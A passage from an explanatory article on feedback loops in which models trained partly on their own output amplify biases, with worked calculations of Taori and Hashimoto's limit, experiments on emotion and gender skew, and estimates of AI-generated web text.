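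A new group of people then did the same task, each time giving their own answer before seeing the classifier's. Before they saw any of its answers, they chose "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the experiment, this rose to 56.3% on average and 61.4% in the last block. When people saw other people's answers instead, their bias didn't grow.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because the labels were noisy. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on accurate labels with a three-point lean towards sadness, it reproduced the lean. When they trained it on random labels with the same lean, it output "more sad" every time, just as greedy decoding always picks the most common answer when prompts are uninformative. They did not train a second classifier on the shifted judgements.

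### How a skew grows from one model to the next

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) analyzed what happens when training continues on data that includes the model's own output. A developer first trains a model on human examples. People then publish a mixture of new human examples and the model's output, and the developer retrains the model on everything published so far.

The idea is easy to apply to a world in which every text is either joyful or sad. Let $p_t$ be joy's share of the training texts after $t$ rounds, and $N_t$ the number of texts. Each round adds $m$ new human texts, of which a share $h$ are joyful, and $k$ texts from the model. If a model trained on a collection with joy share $p$ produces joy with a share $g(p)$, then

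$$p_{t+1} = \frac{N_t\,p_t + m\,h + k\,g(p_t)}{N_t + m + k}$$

A model that samples faithfully has $g(p) = p$. If the collection starts with the same joy share as human text, each part of the sum keeps that share, so the collection's joy share stays the same. If prompts reveal nothing about the emotion, a model that always gives the most likely answer has $g(p) = 1$ whenever joy is in the majority.

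Suppose the collection starts with 100 human texts, 60 of them joyful, and each round adds 20 human texts and 80 from the model. With the likeliest answer, the first round adds 12 joyful human texts and 80 joyful model texts, so 152 of 200 texts are now joyful. The table also shows a model that samples at a temperature of 0.5, and one that always gives the likeliest answer when half of the new texts are human:

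| Joy's share of the training texts | Faithful sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Likeliest answer | Likeliest answer, half of new texts human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Round 1 | 60% | 63.7% | 76% | 70% |
| Round 2 | 60% | 66.6% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Round 3 | 60% | 68.9% | 84% | 75% |
| Long run | 60% | 91% | 92% | 80% |

With a lower temperature, the skew grows slowly at first but ends up almost as large, because each model exaggerates the skew that the previous one enlarged. New human texts keep some sadness in the collection, so joy never reaches 100%.

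Taori and Hashimoto proved a general limit. Suppose a model never moves joy's share by more than $\delta$ points from that of its training data. In the worst case, it adds $\delta$ every time, and the collection stops changing only when the new texts have the same joy share as the old ones:

$$p = \frac{m\,h + k\,(p + \delta)}{m + k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = h + \frac{k}{m}\,\delta$$

The model's output is another $\delta$ higher, so it exceeds the joy share of human text by

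$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If the model adds two points and 80% of new texts come from models, its output can end up ten points above human text. The limit is four points if half of the new texts are human, and there is no useful limit if none are.

The calculation assumes that people's writing stays the same, but the experiments with suggestions make this doubtful. If the joy share of new human texts rose from 60% to 65%, the joy share of the training data would gradually rise to 65% even with a perfect sampler.

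### Feedback experiments with text and images

To test their theory on text, Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 to complete sentences from web pages, many of them toxic. They started with 20,000 human examples and added 1,000 human and 4,000 generated ones per round. One version used top-p sampling at 0.9, which is close to plain sampling, and another used beam search. These are the results before and after 13 rounds of feedback:

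| Measure | Top-p sampling | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic texts | 14.5% → 14.5% | 14.5% → 11.5% |
| Quotation marks per text | 0.4 → 0.6 | 2.5 → 5.7 |

The researchers counted quotation marks because the most repetitive texts were full of them. Repetition more than doubled with beam search and exceeded the theoretical limit, probably because the limit used the first model's error and later models had larger errors.

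Toxic texts made up 23% of the original data. Their share was 8.5 percentage points lower in the first model's output, before any feedback, and fell only three more points over thirteen rounds with beam search. Since toxic texts were a minority, this decline resembles amplification of the majority, but the experiment measured toxicity, not emotions such as joy, sadness or anger.

In image labelling, the effect of feedback depends on how biased the first model is. For activities in which women made up about 70% of the people pictured, the first model named a woman 90% of the time. After 16 rounds of feedback, that figure rose to 97% when models supplied 80% of the new labels, and to 95% when they supplied half. In another test, half of the pictures showed dogs and the first model was nearly unbiased. Ninety rounds of feedback raised the share of "dog" labels by less than one percentage point.

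### Synthetic data since then

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) reports that longer chains of models learning from each other's text sometimes collapse towards the most likely outputs and lose the rare ones. Rare outputs can disappear even with faithful sampling if each model learns only from its predecessor. An emotion with a 1% share has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100 texts, and a model trained only on that sample can't restore it.

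Keeping human text in the training data limits the drift. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) cites work showing that adding generated text to the original human text, instead of replacing the human text, can prevent collapse. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) proposes detecting generated text before training.

A skew can also build up without retraining. Perez and colleagues had models rephrase, continue or take inspiration from each other's texts for 50 steps, and tracked positivity among other properties. The final texts often differed significantly from those after one step, and they converged more strongly when the instructions were open-ended than when they were tightly constrained.

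The effect of feedback depends on how much generated text reaches the training data. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that nearly 25% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated text by August 2026, and that the share was lowest among the most central pages in the web's network. The Decoder reports about 35% for websites newly published by mid-2025, counting text that people wrote with AI help.

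If 35% of new training texts came entirely from models, Taori and Hashimoto's limit would be about 1.5 times the model's own exaggeration. A model that added five percentage points to joy's share could then end up 7.7 points above human text. Feedback would account for only 2.7 of those points, but it would become the larger part if the share of generated text kept rising.

It is also uncertain which emotion feedback would amplify. In the web study that The Decoder describes, AI text scored 107% higher on positive sentiment than human text. Some of this gap may come from where AI text appears. It is more common on commercial sites than on government or university ones, and advertising is cheerful whether a person or a model writes it. *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), a survey of earlier studies, reports that AI text is consistently more neutral than human text, but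 that results for positive and negative sentiment conflict. Feedback could therefore make later models more neutral instead of more joyful.
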